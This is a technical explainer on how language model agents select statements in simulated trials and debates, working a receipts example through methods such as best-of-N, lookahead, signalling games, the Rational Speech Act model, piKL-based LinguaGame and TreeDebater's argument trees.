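# How language model agents choose what to say in debates and simulated trials

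## What it means for a model to choose its next statement

A language model agent is a language model with an assigned role, such as lawyer, debater or judge, that exchanges messages with other agents or with people. In a debate or simulated trial, the agents take turns making one statement, or utterance, at a time. An agent can say the first thing it generates, or it can write several drafts and pick one, usually by predicting how a listener will react to each. Methods for choosing among drafts draw on game theory and linguistics, and they differ in whose reaction they predict and how much computation they use to predict it.

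*LinguaGame* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one turn in a civil case to illustrate a method for choosing the statement that a listener will understand as intended. The plaintiff claims the cost of medical treatment and offers receipts as evidence. The defence lawyer, a language model agent, has three draft responses. The first raises no objection, the second contends that the receipts are not legally valid, and the third suggests that somebody stole them.

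### Drafting and scoring

To choose a statement, the model first generates candidates, and then a scorer ranks them. The scorer may be the same model under a different prompt, another model, or a calculation on the probabilities that the model gives to its own words. A poor scorer may pick the accusation of theft over a better draft. But even a good scorer cannot select a good statement if the model hasn't generated one. For example, the defence might do best to accept the receipts and dispute whether the accident caused the injury, but none of these three drafts does that.

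Some scores rate a draft without predicting how anyone will react to it. In *R-Debater* (2025), a system for generating debate speeches, one agent checks whether a draft keeps to its assigned side, addresses the point at issue and follows the intended pattern of argument. If the draft fails, another agent rewrites it, and the check repeats until the draft passes.

A score that predicts a reaction can predict the listener's understanding, the opponent's reply or the judge's decision. These three predictions can favour different statements, even in the receipts case. Suppose the defence plans to challenge the legality of the evidence, several receipts lack the hospital's stamp, the plaintiff's lawyer can produce payment records for most of the unstamped receipts, and nobody has any evidence of theft.

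A listener will immediately recognise the second draft as a challenge to legality. The third is less clear, since it could be a point about how the plaintiff got the receipts or just an attack on the plaintiff's character, and the first conveys no challenge. The ranking changes if the drafts are judged by how well they withstand the opponent's best reply. The plaintiff's lawyer has nothing to rebut in the first, can partly answer the second with the payment records, and can defeat the third by asking for proof. The ranking changes again if the drafts are judged by their effect on the judge. The second may get a few unstamped receipts struck from the award, while the first and third let all the receipts in, and the third also makes the defence somewhat less credible for the rest of the case.

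| Draft | Listener recognises the challenge | Opponent's best reply does little damage | Judge reduces the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Not legally valid | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| Stolen | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd |

Changing one fact can change one column without changing another. If every receipt is stamped, the judge will probably think better of a lawyer who accepts them without objecting, so the first draft ranks first in the last column. The listener's column does not change, because a groundless objection can still be clear.

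### Four ways of choosing

Plain prompting is the simplest method. The developer tells the model its role, and the model's first statement goes into the transcript, so each turn takes one model call. A typical prompt, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), tells the model that it is an expert debater, gives it a statement to defend over three rounds, sets a word limit and names the goal of persuading the judge. In the receipts illustration, the drafting model gives the accusation of theft a probability of 0.5, the legal objection 0.3 and silence 0.2, so with plain prompting it would accuse somebody of theft about half the time. A model can still think before it speaks under plain prompting. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave their debaters a private scratchpad that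 the other participants could not see. A model may well compare alternatives there, so plain prompting is less distinct from the other methods than the number of calls suggests.

With reranking, a model reads all the drafts and picks one in a single judgment. In their baseline, Ye and colleagues give the model the dialogue so far and three drafts, and ask it for the most appropriate next utterance. If one call writes all three drafts, as in their system, the turn takes two calls. The model may consider the judge or the opponent when it picks, but the procedure never requires it to write down what either would do.

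In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N candidate statements, a preference model (a model that rates how well a text would please some audience) scores them, and the model uses the one with the highest score. Khan and colleagues used N up to 16 and prompted the preference model to favour statements that would persuade a judge. The debaters could read the story under discussion but the judge could not, so the researchers withheld it from the preference model too. If the preference model rates candidates one at a time, each turn takes 2N model calls, or six in the receipts example and 32 at N = 16. Used this way, best-of-N predicts the judge's reaction to a statement before anyone has answered it.

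Lookahead simulates the answer too. For each draft about the receipts, one call plays the plaintiff's lawyer and writes a reply, and another plays the judge and estimates the verdict. Three drafts, three replies and three verdicts make nine calls. The strategic prosecutor in Aryan's *Conversation Games and a Strategic View of the Turing Test* (2025) runs ten simulated conversations, one step deep, to choose its next question. Looking further ahead multiplies the number of calls. With three replies to each draft, three answers to each reply and a verdict on every ending, the same turn takes 66 calls. In *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) do much of this work before the debate starts, using a tree of arguments and counterarguments in which a strong counterargument lowers the score of the argument above it. All these methods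 depend on how well the opponent is simulated. If the model playing the plaintiff's lawyer leaves out the payment records, the legal objection will look stronger than it is.

### The turn as a game

Game theory applies where one party's best action depends on what it expects others to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains this with a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, rocks sometimes fall on the second, and cobras live on the third. The traveller only has to compare the risks, because rocks and cobras don't adjust to the traveller's plans. If a pursuer with a gun is waiting on the far bank, the safe bridge may be the worst choice, because she will expect the traveller to use it. The defence lawyer also faces an opponent who tries to predict the next move. A plaintiff's lawyer who expects an objection to the receipts will bring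 the payment records, and a defence lawyer who expects that may prefer to contest something else.

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves open to them, and numerical payoffs that measure how much each player values each outcome. Aryan models a criminal trial as a "verdict game". The players are the prosecution and the defence, and their moves are utterances. The judge is not a player and has no aims of its own. It reads the conversation after each exchange and returns guilty, not guilty or continue. A guilty verdict gives the prosecution +1 and the defence −1, and an acquittal reverses the signs. If the exchanges run out with no verdict, the defence wins, which reflects the presumption of innocence.

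Aryan's trial is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always an equal loss for the other. In a common-interest game, the players want the same outcome, like two people trying to meet in a strange town without telephones. Most real situations fall between the two, and *Some Fundamental Distinctions, Categories, and Terminology*, an outline of the field, lists them as variable-sum or mixed-motive games. In the receipts turn, the lawyers are opposed over the award, but the trial can hardly proceed unless each understands what the other is claiming. Ye and colleagues model only this shared interest, rewarding speaker and listener alike when the listener correctly infers the speaker's purpose, so their model leaves out a lawyer who gains by being vague.

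Ye and colleagues use a signalling game as their model. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines the basic form, in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not, called the sender's type. The sender picks a signal, the receiver sees it and acts, and the payoffs may depend on the type, the signal and the action. In the standard example, a worker knows her own ability, but an employer sees only her education and sets her wage on that basis. In court, the hidden information might be whether the defence has found a real defect in the receipts. In Ye and colleagues' model, it is the speaker's intent (what the speaker wants the utterance to achieve) and strategy (the kind of argument chosen to achieve it).

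How much a signal reveals depends on who else would have sent it. Suppose that half of all defence lawyers in this position have found a real defect. Those who have one always object, and those who have none object a quarter of the time. By Bayes' rule a judge who hears an objection should put the chance of a real defect at

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8.

If every lawyer objects whether or not there is a defect, an objection carries no information and the probability of a defect stays at 0.5. If lawyers object only when there is a defect, an objection raises that probability to 1.

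A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation. Sobel calls an equilibrium separating when different types send different signals, and pooling when all types send the same signal. If lawyers lose nothing by making a groundless objection and it might reduce the award, those who have no defect to point to will object as well, and separation breaks down. It can survive if they lose more by a groundless objection than they gain. Signalling games typically have many equilibria, some informative and some useless to the receiver, so a procedure that reaches an equilibrium may still have reached a bad one.

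Aryan points out that a conversation with a limited number of turns, each of limited length, is a finite game, so the standard minimax method could in principle solve the trial. Minimax works backwards from the possible endings, assuming at every step that each side picks the move that is best for itself and therefore worst for the other. In practice, there are too many possible moves to search. A vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10<sup>80</sup> strings of twenty words. Even if only one string in 10<sup>60</sup> made sense, the defence lawyer would still have 10<sup>20</sup> possible responses to the receipts, and the plaintiff's lawyer would have as many replies to each.

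Scoring the endings is also hard. Wang and colleagues note that Go has rules that determine the winner, whereas a debater wins by persuading an audience or a judge, which a program can only estimate. Practical methods therefore search a tiny part of the game. They sample a few likely statements, or they first choose a general strategy, such as drawing out contradictions, and consider only statements that fit it. If a program computes an equilibrium over three drafts, the result is an equilibrium of a game in which those drafts are the only possible statements.

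### Debates and trials as test settings

Debates and trials suit this research because much of their structure is fixed. Each agent has a side, the agents take turns, and someone usually decides the winner at the end. An experimenter can count wins without knowing which side was right. Khan and colleagues have debaters swap answers and average the results, so that no debater has an advantage from being given the easier side. Wang and colleagues use a simplified Oxford-style format with four minutes for the opening, four for rebuttal and two for closing. Their audience votes before and after the debate, and the side that gains more votes wins.

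The same fixed rules also exclude much of what lawyers and debaters do. The prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* forbids the debater to concede or abandon its statement, while a real advocate often gives up a weak point to protect a strong one. The first receipts draft is a concession of this kind. Ye and colleagues do allow conceding in their debates, as one of six possible intents. In their courtroom, every role can read the same case material, which comes from a real written judgment, so neither side can surprise the other with a document. The procedure runs from the presentation of evidence to the judgment, with no stage for a settlement. Aryan acknowledges that the verdict game handles non-binary questions poorly and that judges who ask their own questions complicate it. The payoffs in its trial version also ignore whether the accused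 is guilty. Success in these settings means winning, and separate evidence is needed to show whether winning goes with being right. That evidence matters most to researchers who propose debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

"Debate" also names a different technique, in which several models discuss a problem to reach a better joint answer. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had three copies of a ChatGPT-era model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise over two rounds. Accuracy on arithmetic problems was 82%, against 67% for one model alone and 69% for a majority vote. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, cites several later comparisons in which debate does not reliably beat one well-prompted model or repeated sampling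 from it. Qian also put 50 opinion questions to committees of two or three recent models, and in 92 to 97% of comparisons a member ended on the option it had started with.

With the joint-answer technique, three models would discuss whether the receipts are valid until they agreed, and none would represent a client. A model that changed its mind for a good reason would have done its job, whereas an assigned debater would have lost by doing the same. Results from one kind of debate therefore do not carry over to the other. Some protocols mix the two. The prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) assigns each debater an answer to defend before a judge, but also tells it to adopt valid points and converge on the best-supported conclusion. A debater that gives way to a better argument follows the second instruction but breaks the first.

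## Choosing the statement the listener will understand as intended

Lawyers who want opposite verdicts still need to understand each other. Suppose the defence challenges the legality of the receipts and the plaintiff's lawyer mistakes this for an accusation of theft. She will answer the accusation, the judge may never rule on legality, and the defence will have wasted its turn. If misunderstanding is the main risk, the best draft is the one that most reliably lets a listener identify the speaker's intent and strategy. Ye and colleagues designed LinguaGame on that principle.

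An agent has good reasons to choose the statement its listener is most likely to understand as intended. An argument cannot persuade a judge who has not followed it, so most ways of winning require the judge to understand the argument. A prediction about understanding is also easier to check than a prediction about the verdict. The speaker knows what it meant, so it can compare the listener's guess with that meaning as soon as the draft exists. The verdict comes many turns later and depends on everything else in the trial.

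The same kind of score also works in different settings. Ye and colleagues moved it from court to debate by replacing only the list of possible intents and strategies, and each list took them about two hours to write. By contrast, a model trained to predict verdicts in Chinese civil cases would be little help in a debate about abortion.

### Signals and speech acts

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described a signalling game in which each state of the world has one right action and both players want the receiver to take it. Suppose a lawyer either disputes a receipt or accepts it, and can signal which only by raising a red or blue card. There are two perfect solutions, which Lewis called signalling systems. Red can mean "dispute" and blue "accept", or the reverse. The colours have no meaning beforehand and acquire one because both players use them in the same way.

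Words already have meanings, which rules out most of the arbitrary solutions. But the words don't always show what the speaker is using them to do. "Where did you get these receipts?" could be a request for information or a challenge to the evidence. John Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969) treats an utterance as an action that expresses the speaker's intention as well as content. Ye and colleagues draw on Searle when they make intent and strategy the hidden information in their game.

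### The Rational Speech Act model

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned this kind of inference into a calculation in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012). Their Rational Speech Act model defines speakers and listeners in terms of each other. It starts with a literal listener, who knows only what words mean. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) gives this listener's probability for a meaning m after an utterance u as

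L<sub>0</sub>(m | u) ∝ l(m, u) · P(m),

where l(m, u) measures how well the utterance describes the meaning, P(m) is the probability of the meaning beforehand, and ∝ means "in proportion to". The speaker then prefers utterances that lead the literal listener to the intended meaning, minus a cost c(u) for effort. *(RSA)^2* (2025), which extends the model to figurative language, restates Frank and Goodman's original speaker equation in a form equivalent to

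S<sub>1</sub>(u | m) ∝ exp(α · [log L<sub>0</sub>(m | u) − c(u)]).

The number α controls how strictly the speaker optimises. At α = 0 the speaker picks at random, and as α grows the speaker settles on the single best utterance. Finally, a pragmatic listener reasons backwards from this speaker by Bayes' rule:

L<sub>1</sub>(m | u) ∝ S<sub>1</sub>(u | m) · P(m).

*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) explains the model with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker must identify one of them by saying "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". A literal listener who hears "blue" gives the two blue objects a probability of one half each. But a speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits only that object. With α = 1, no costs and equally likely objects, that speaker says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue"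 one third, while a speaker who meant the blue square says "blue" half the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33) = 0.6. At α = 4, which makes the speaker favor the more informative word more strongly, the probability is 0.89.

People reason roughly like this in small games. In *Regularized Conventions*, Jacob, Farina and Andreas compared several models with human judgements in four such games. With each model at its best settings, the literal listener's predictions correlated with the human judgements at 0.74 and the Rational Speech Act model's at 0.95. On a larger dataset, where people described colours in their own words, the literal listener identified the intended colour 83.3% of the time and the Rational Speech Act model 83.4%. The literal model in that test already takes all three displayed colours into account,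 so reasoning about the speaker adds less. A language model that reads a draft after the whole dialogue is probably closer to this case than to the small games.

The original model also needs a complete list of possible meanings and utterances, and it covers only a single exchange. *Collaborative Rational Speech Act* (Estienne, Ben Zenou and colleagues, 2025) extends it to dialogue over several turns. Ye and colleagues ask the listener about nine broad intents, which fit in a short prompt, so they don't have to list everything a lawyer might mean.

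### The Consensus Game and piKL

LinguaGame's method of finding an equilibrium comes from work on factual questions. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) starts from an inconsistency in language models. A model may choose one city when picking Barack Obama's birthplace from a list, but rate another as more likely to be correct when judging each city separately.

One method turns two ways of asking a language model a question into two players in a game, a generator and a discriminator. A random draw determines whether the generator must give a correct or an incorrect answer, and the generator picks one from a fixed list. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which kind the generator was trying to give. Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

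The generator and discriminator can agree perfectly on a false answer. The generator could say "Nairobi" when asked for a correct answer and "Honolulu" when asked for an incorrect one, and the discriminator could interpret the answers that way. Both would get the full payoff, and neither could gain by changing alone. Similarly, in the receipts case, a defence lawyer could say "no objection" as a code for a challenge to legality, to a listener who knows the code. To exclude such solutions, Jacob and colleagues penalise each player for moving away from its initial policy, which comes from the language model's probabilities.

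The penalty and the algorithm, called piKL, come from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players move at the same time. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, wanted an agent that played well without becoming unlike a human player. They first trained a policy to imitate people. They then subtracted from the agent's reward a multiple λ of the KL divergence between its policy π and the imitation policy τ, which they call the anchor:

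KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a) · log[π(a) / τ(a)].

This penalty is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as π puts more weight on actions that are rare under τ. In Diplomacy, where the anchor τ came from human games, an agent with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. LinguaGame instead uses the model's own initial preference among its drafts as the anchor, so the penalty keeps the speaker close to plain prompting, whether or not a person would talk that way.

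piKL works in rounds. In each round, a player calculates how well each of its actions would have done against the other players' past behaviour, and combines that value with the anchor to get a new policy. It is a no-regret method, which means that over many rounds a player's average payoff falls short of the best fixed policy in hindsight by an amount that shrinks towards zero. For the Consensus Game, this guarantees that average joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium of the penalised game. That is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium. It requires only that no player would gain by abandoning the joint pattern of play for one fixed choice. Jacob and colleagues note that a small change to the penalty would guarantee a Nash equilibrium, but they left it out because the method converged well without it.

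Jacob and colleagues report encouraging results, but the game accounts for only part of the gain. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard grade-school science questions, the small model LLaMA-7B got 47.3% right when it chose its most probable answer and 58.3% with the discriminator's policy after the equilibrium search. Before the game, however, they adjust the generator's probabilities by comparing how likely the model is to give an answer when asked for a correct one and when asked for an incorrect one. This adjustment alone raised accuracy to 56.5%. On 200 questions about helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the larger LLaMA-13B scored 69.2% with the discriminator's initial policy and 61.1% after the game, although it reached 70.6% with other penalty settings.

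The Consensus Game and the Rational Speech Act model are more similar than their origins suggest. In *Regularized Conventions*, Jacob and colleagues apply piKL to a speaker and a listener, anchoring both to the ordinary meanings of words. If all meanings are equally likely and utterances carry no penalty, the update resembles the Rational Speech Act recursion with two differences. Each player responds to an average of the other's earlier policies instead of the latest one, and both give less weight to uses that ordinary meaning makes improbable.

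### LinguaGame step by step

LinguaGame runs a new game before every utterance. The agent about to speak is the sender, and the agent due to reply is the receiver. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, both agents ran on Qwen2.5-32B.

The sender first chooses an intent from a fixed list. The nine court intents are submitting, proceeding, presenting, verifying, asserting, questioning, proving, refuting and ruling. Four of these have strategies, twelve in total. Verifying, which means accepting or challenging the other side's evidence, has six, including approving the evidence, challenging its legality and challenging its authenticity. Proving and refuting can each rest on facts or on law, and submitting can be a well-grounded claim or "strategic overreach", an exaggerated claim that tests the court's limits. Debates have six intents (claiming, challenging, counter-arguing, clarifying, conceding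 and summarising) and eight strategies, such as drawing an analogy or undermining a source. Practising Chinese judges and lawyers advised on the court lists, and the debate lists follow published argumentation schemes. In the receipts turn, the defence chooses verifying as its intent and challenging legality as its strategy.

The model chooses by printing a single number from the list. The program also records how probable each of the other numbers was and uses those probabilities as a prior p(i, s) over intents i and strategies s.

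The sender then drafts three utterances that carry out the chosen intent and strategy. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a probability. Ye and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each draft and calculate the sender's initial policy from the totals.

Next, the receiver reads each draft and infers the intent from the full list. It infers the strategy separately, but only from the strategies that belong to the speaker's true intent. For "the receipts are not legally valid", it therefore chooses among only the six strategies for verifying evidence. Ye and colleagues narrow the list to avoid working through every combination of intent and strategy. A real opponent would not have the options narrowed this way, so the strategy scores are probably somewhat too high.

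If each choice and each inference takes one call, the turn has used nine calls by this point, as many as one-step lookahead over three drafts. The rest is arithmetic. Sender and receiver share a payoff, which is the chance that the receiver recovers what the sender meant:

U<sub>shared</sub> = Σ<sub>i,s</sub> p(i, s) Σ<sub>u</sub> π<sub>S</sub>(u | i, s) · [w · π<sub>R</sub>(i | u) + (1 − w) · π<sub>R</sub>(s | u)].

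Here π<sub>S</sub>(u | i, s) is the probability that the sender uses draft u to express that intent and strategy, and the two π<sub>R</sub> terms are the probabilities that the receiver infers the intent and the strategy correctly. The weight w is 0.5, so that intent and strategy count equally, or 1 for an intent such as ruling that has no strategies. The sender's own utility subtracts the penalty for leaving its initial policy π<sub>S</sub><sup>0</sup>:

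U<sub>S</sub> = U<sub>shared</sub> − λ · KL(π<sub>S</sub> ‖ π<sub>S</sub><sup>0</sup>).

The receiver's utility has the same form. In round t, the program gives each draft a score Q, using the average of the receiver's policies so far (marked with a bar):

Q<sup>t</sup>(u) = w · π̄<sub>R</sub>(i | u) + (1 − w) · π̄<sub>R</sub>(s | u).

The sender's new probabilities are then

π<sub>S</sub><sup>t+1</sup>(u | i, s) ∝ exp( [Q<sup>t</sup>(u) + λ · log π<sub>S</sub><sup>0</sup>(u | i, s)] / [η + λ/t] ),

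where η is a learning rate. Ye and colleagues set both λ and η to 0.1 and run 5,000 rounds. Jacob and colleagues measured about 40 microseconds per round in the Consensus Game, usually with four candidates, so 5,000 rounds should take around a fifth of a second. The sender then speaks the draft with the highest probability. The program discards the other drafts, the inferences and the updated policies, and the opponent sees only the chosen utterance.

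Ye and colleagues' denominator differs slightly from the one in *The Consensus Game*, which is 1/(ηt) + λ. With η and λ both set to 0.1, Ye and colleagues' version falls from 0.2 in the first round towards 0.1, and the earlier version falls from 10.1 to about 0.102. The two give nearly the same final policy, though the earlier version barely separates the drafts at first. If η and λ were unequal, the final policies would differ. Ye and colleagues have released their code, so anyone using other values can check which version it runs.

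### One update on the receipts

In Ye and colleagues' illustration, the game changes the probabilities of the three drafts from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Their figure leaves out the receiver's scores. The scores in this table are invented to show how an update works, so the result differs slightly from theirs.

| Draft | Chance of right intent | Chance of right strategy | Q | Initial probability | After one update |
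|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Not legally valid | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Stolen | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

A listener who hears "no objection" can correctly identify the lawyer's intent to respond to the evidence, but will take the statement as approval.

In the first round the denominator is 0.1 + 0.1/1 = 0.2. The natural logarithm of 0.3 is −1.204, so the second draft's exponent is

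(0.85 − 0.1 × 1.204) / 0.2 = 3.65,

and exp(3.65) is about 38.4. The same calculation gives 2.3 for the first draft and 5.2 for the third. The three numbers add up to 45.9, and dividing each by that total gives 0.05, 0.84 and 0.11. The second draft wins, although the model initially preferred to accuse somebody of theft.

The update raises the average Q of a draft sampled from the policy from 0.52 to 0.77. The KL divergence between the old and new policies is about 0.62, so at λ = 0.1 the sender's penalty is 0.06, which is small compared with the gain. If Q stayed the same, later rounds would raise the second draft's probability to 0.98.

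Q changes because the receiver updates its policy too. As the sender uses the second draft more often for a challenge to legality, the receiver does better by reading it that way, which raises the draft's score in the next round. The receiver is also penalized for moving away from its initial policy, so the sender and receiver can't easily develop a private code.

It is less clear what this mutual adjustment achieves. The opponent who has to answer the utterance takes no part in the 5,000 rounds, so it reads the winning draft much as the receiver did before the first update. Any extra understanding the two policies develop is lost when the program discards them, so nearly all the useful information is in the receiver's initial scores. Stopping after one round would test what the other 4,999 add.

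### How far a clear draft can overtake a likely one

Ye and colleagues do not discuss how unlikely a draft can be and still win, but a limit follows from their formula. The denominator is the same for every draft, so it affects how large the winner's probability is and not which draft wins. Draft a beats draft b if

Q(a) + λ · log π<sub>S</sub><sup>0</sup>(a) > Q(b) + λ · log π<sub>S</sub><sup>0</sup>(b).

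Q is an average of probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1, and the Q values of two drafts differ by at most 1. Dividing that difference by λ = 0.1 gives at most 10, so a can overtake b only if its summed log-probability is less than 10 nats (natural-log units) below b's, meaning that b is less than about 22,000 times as probable as a.

Whole utterances can easily differ by more than that. Summed log-probabilities favour short utterances because each extra token can only lower the total. If each token lowers the total by half a nat on average, a draft that is 20 tokens longer than its rival starts 10 nats behind, which is more than the receiver's score can make up. The chosen utterances in Ye and colleagues' paper average 70 tokens in court and 125 in debate, so a difference of 20 tokens between drafts would not be unusual.

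The practical limit is usually much tighter than 10 nats, because a clearer draft can make up only ten times its lead in Q. In the receipts example, the second draft leads the third by 0.45, which is worth 4.5 nats, and it starts only half a nat behind. But the example is unusually favourable to the game, because one draft offers "no objection" as a challenge to legality. A model that followed the prompt wouldn't do this, since the prompt asks for three drafts that all carry out the same intent and strategy. Three competent challenges might score 0.85, 0.83 and 0.80. The clearest could then overtake the least clear only if it started less than half a nat behind, which is the amount a single token subtracts in the example above. In most turns, the draft the model initially ranked first would therefore win anyway, and in Ye and colleagues' experiments the game changed the choice in only 16.8%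 of utterances. Judging by their averages, the game doesn't seem to have shortened speech overall. In court, the system averaged 65 tokens per utterance without the game, slightly fewer than with it.

Some preference for predictable wording is reasonable. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*, by Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair, models how speakers choose among different ways of expressing one fixed intent. Surprisal is negative log-probability, and, as the title states, minimising it predicts which version speakers produce. LinguaGame's penalty has an effect similar to penalising surprisal, but a raw sum mixes predictability with length.

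Dividing each sum by the number of tokens would remove most of the advantage of short drafts. Alternatively, a designer could compare a draft's probability under the chosen intent with its probability under other intents, the adjustment that produced most of LLaMA-7B's improvement on the science questions. A long draft is improbable under all of them, so the effect of length would largely cancel. The order of the drafts could also matter. Because one call writes all three, the first two are already in the model's context when it assigns probabilities to the third, and any phrase the third repeats will get a higher probability.

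The Rational Speech Act speaker has no such ceiling, because its equation uses the logarithm of the listener's probability. Suppose the listener has a 10% chance of reading one draft correctly and a 0.1% chance of reading another correctly. At α = 1, the clearer draft gains 4.6 nats on the other in the Rational Speech Act model and 1 nat in LinguaGame. A fluent draft that nobody could understand could therefore still win in LinguaGame, though it would eventually lose in the Rational Speech Act model.

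### Clear statements that lose

Q measures whether one copy of Qwen2.5-32B can recover what another copy meant. A human judge, or an opponent running on a different model, might find a different draft clearest. Some problems would remain even with a perfect model of the listener. For example, one of the listed strategies is strategic overreach, and the game favours the draft that the other side can most easily recognise as overreach, while a lawyer who exaggerates presumably doesn't want the other side to notice.

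LinguaGame also does not predict the opponent's reply or the verdict. The objection to legality would score 0.85 with or without the plaintiff's payment records, and even if the judge had already rejected it twice.

The decision whether to challenge legality matters most for the award, and the sender makes it before the game begins. LinguaGame uses ordinary prompting for this step, with one or two calls that pick numbers from a list. If challenging legality is a mistake, the game will help the defence make the wrong argument clearly. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether clearer communication improves results in tasks judged by their outcome.

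## Choosing the statement that holds up against the opponent's reply

A judge in an adversarial trial decides after hearing both sides. By the time the judge weighs the objection to the receipts, the plaintiff's lawyer has answered it with the payment records and perhaps called it a delaying tactic. On this view, the value of a statement depends on how well it holds up against the best reply, so even a perfectly clear statement has little value if one document can defeat it.

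Unlike a misunderstanding, a damaging reply is deliberate. The opponent has read the same transcript, wants the opposite verdict and speaks next, so planning for an average reply understates the danger. Planning for the opponent's best reply also gives a guarantee that choosing by clarity does not. If the defence correctly works out the worst result that can follow each draft and picks the draft whose worst result is least bad, no opponent can push it below that result, and a weak opponent may let it do better.

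A useful score has to count what a statement achieves as well as what the reply takes away. The draft that raises no objection gives the plaintiff's lawyer nothing to rebut, but it also gains nothing. A lawyer who always expects a perfect opponent will be too cautious and pass over good arguments that the actual opponent would never have answered.

### The verdict game

Under the rules of Aryan's verdict game, the judge reads the transcript only after the second player has replied to the first, so it considers the first player's words together with the reply.

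Aryan's judge is non-strategic, meaning it is a fixed rule for turning transcripts into outcomes. The players only have to predict its decision.

The players may have private types, which make a game harder to solve because one player has to infer something the other knows. In Aryan's interrogation game, the suspect is either guilty or innocent. The interrogator scores +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, while the suspect wants to be cleared either way. The Turing test has the same structure, with "human" and "machine" in place of "innocent" and "guilty". The court version has no types, so it is a game of complete information that minimax could in principle solve.

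Minimax works backwards from the last stage, searching at each stage for the question whose best answer hurts the prosecution least. The solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each side's policy is a best response to the other's from every point in the conversation, including points that good players would never reach.

Aryan's experiment uses an invented case in which a journalist is the victim and her former boyfriend is the suspect. The evidence includes a torn jacket and text messages. Suppose the prosecutor has time for one more question, and the defence gives a vague answer 80% of the time and its best answer 20% of the time. The chances of conviction in this table are made up for illustration.

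| Question about | After a vague answer | After the best answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torn jacket | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Text messages | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Minimax chooses the text messages, because 0.45 is better than 0.20. A prosecutor who goes by the average will ask about the jacket.

Instead of a full search, Aryan's strategic prosecutor uses its ten short simulated conversations to find the question that seems most likely to convince the judge. It won 64% of its simulated trials, compared with 27% for a prosecutor with plain prompting. How closely this approximates minimax depends on how the prosecutor uses the ten conversations. If it tries ten questions with one simulated answer each, it has only a 20% chance of seeing the damaging answer about the jacket. If it simulates ten answers to that one question, the chance rises to 89%, but it has no conversations left for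 the text messages. Aryan gives the search a breadth of ten and a depth of one, which suggests ten questions with one answer each. In that case the prosecutor chooses a question that works well against a typical opponent, but it has no protection against the best one.

### Rehearsing the argument before the debate

Wang and colleagues' system, TreeDebater, does most of its search before the debate, when it doesn't have to answer quickly. It proposes several main claims for its side and builds a "rehearsal tree" from each. Below the claim, a language model writes counterarguments, then answers to them, and so on, so the levels alternate between the two sides. With three replies to every argument and three levels below the claim, a tree holds 40 arguments, including the claim. TreeDebater also builds trees for the claims it expects from the other side.

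Two scoring models rate the arguments. One estimates how strongly an argument attacks the one directly above it, and the other how strongly it supports the one two levels up, which belongs to the same side. The basic score f<sub>0</sub> is the level of support for a main claim, the strength of attack for a counterargument to that claim, and the average of attack and support for anything deeper. The strength score then takes the replies into account:

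f<sub>k</sub>(x) = f<sub>0</sub>(x) − γ · max<sub>y</sub> f<sub>k−1</sub>(y),

where y ranges over the counterarguments to x, k is the number of levels to look ahead, and γ is a number that reduces the weight of later replies. The maximum appears because the opponent will choose its strongest counterargument. Since the opponent's counterargument is itself exposed to an answer, its strength is calculated in the same way.

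Take two claims, each with one counterargument and one answer to it, and set γ to 0.8.

| | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the speaker's side | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Attack on the claim | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Answer to the attack | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Strength at depth 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Strength at depth 1 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Strength at depth 2 | 0.45 | 0.76 |

A scores higher without lookahead, but B scores higher at depth 2. A's side has only a weak answer to the attack on A, so the attack has a strength of 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56, and A's score falls to 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.45. The attack on B has a strength of 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.08, so B's score rises to 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.76.

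B finishes higher than it started because the formula has the opponent attack even when the attack will backfire. A sensible opponent would not attack B, so B would stay at 0.70. B would still beat A, but the formula gives some extra credit to claims when attacking them backfires.

The result also depends on γ, which Wang and colleagues include because a debater may choose to stop responding. A low value therefore suits debates in which many points go unanswered. In this example, B leads at depth 2 when γ is above about 0.39.

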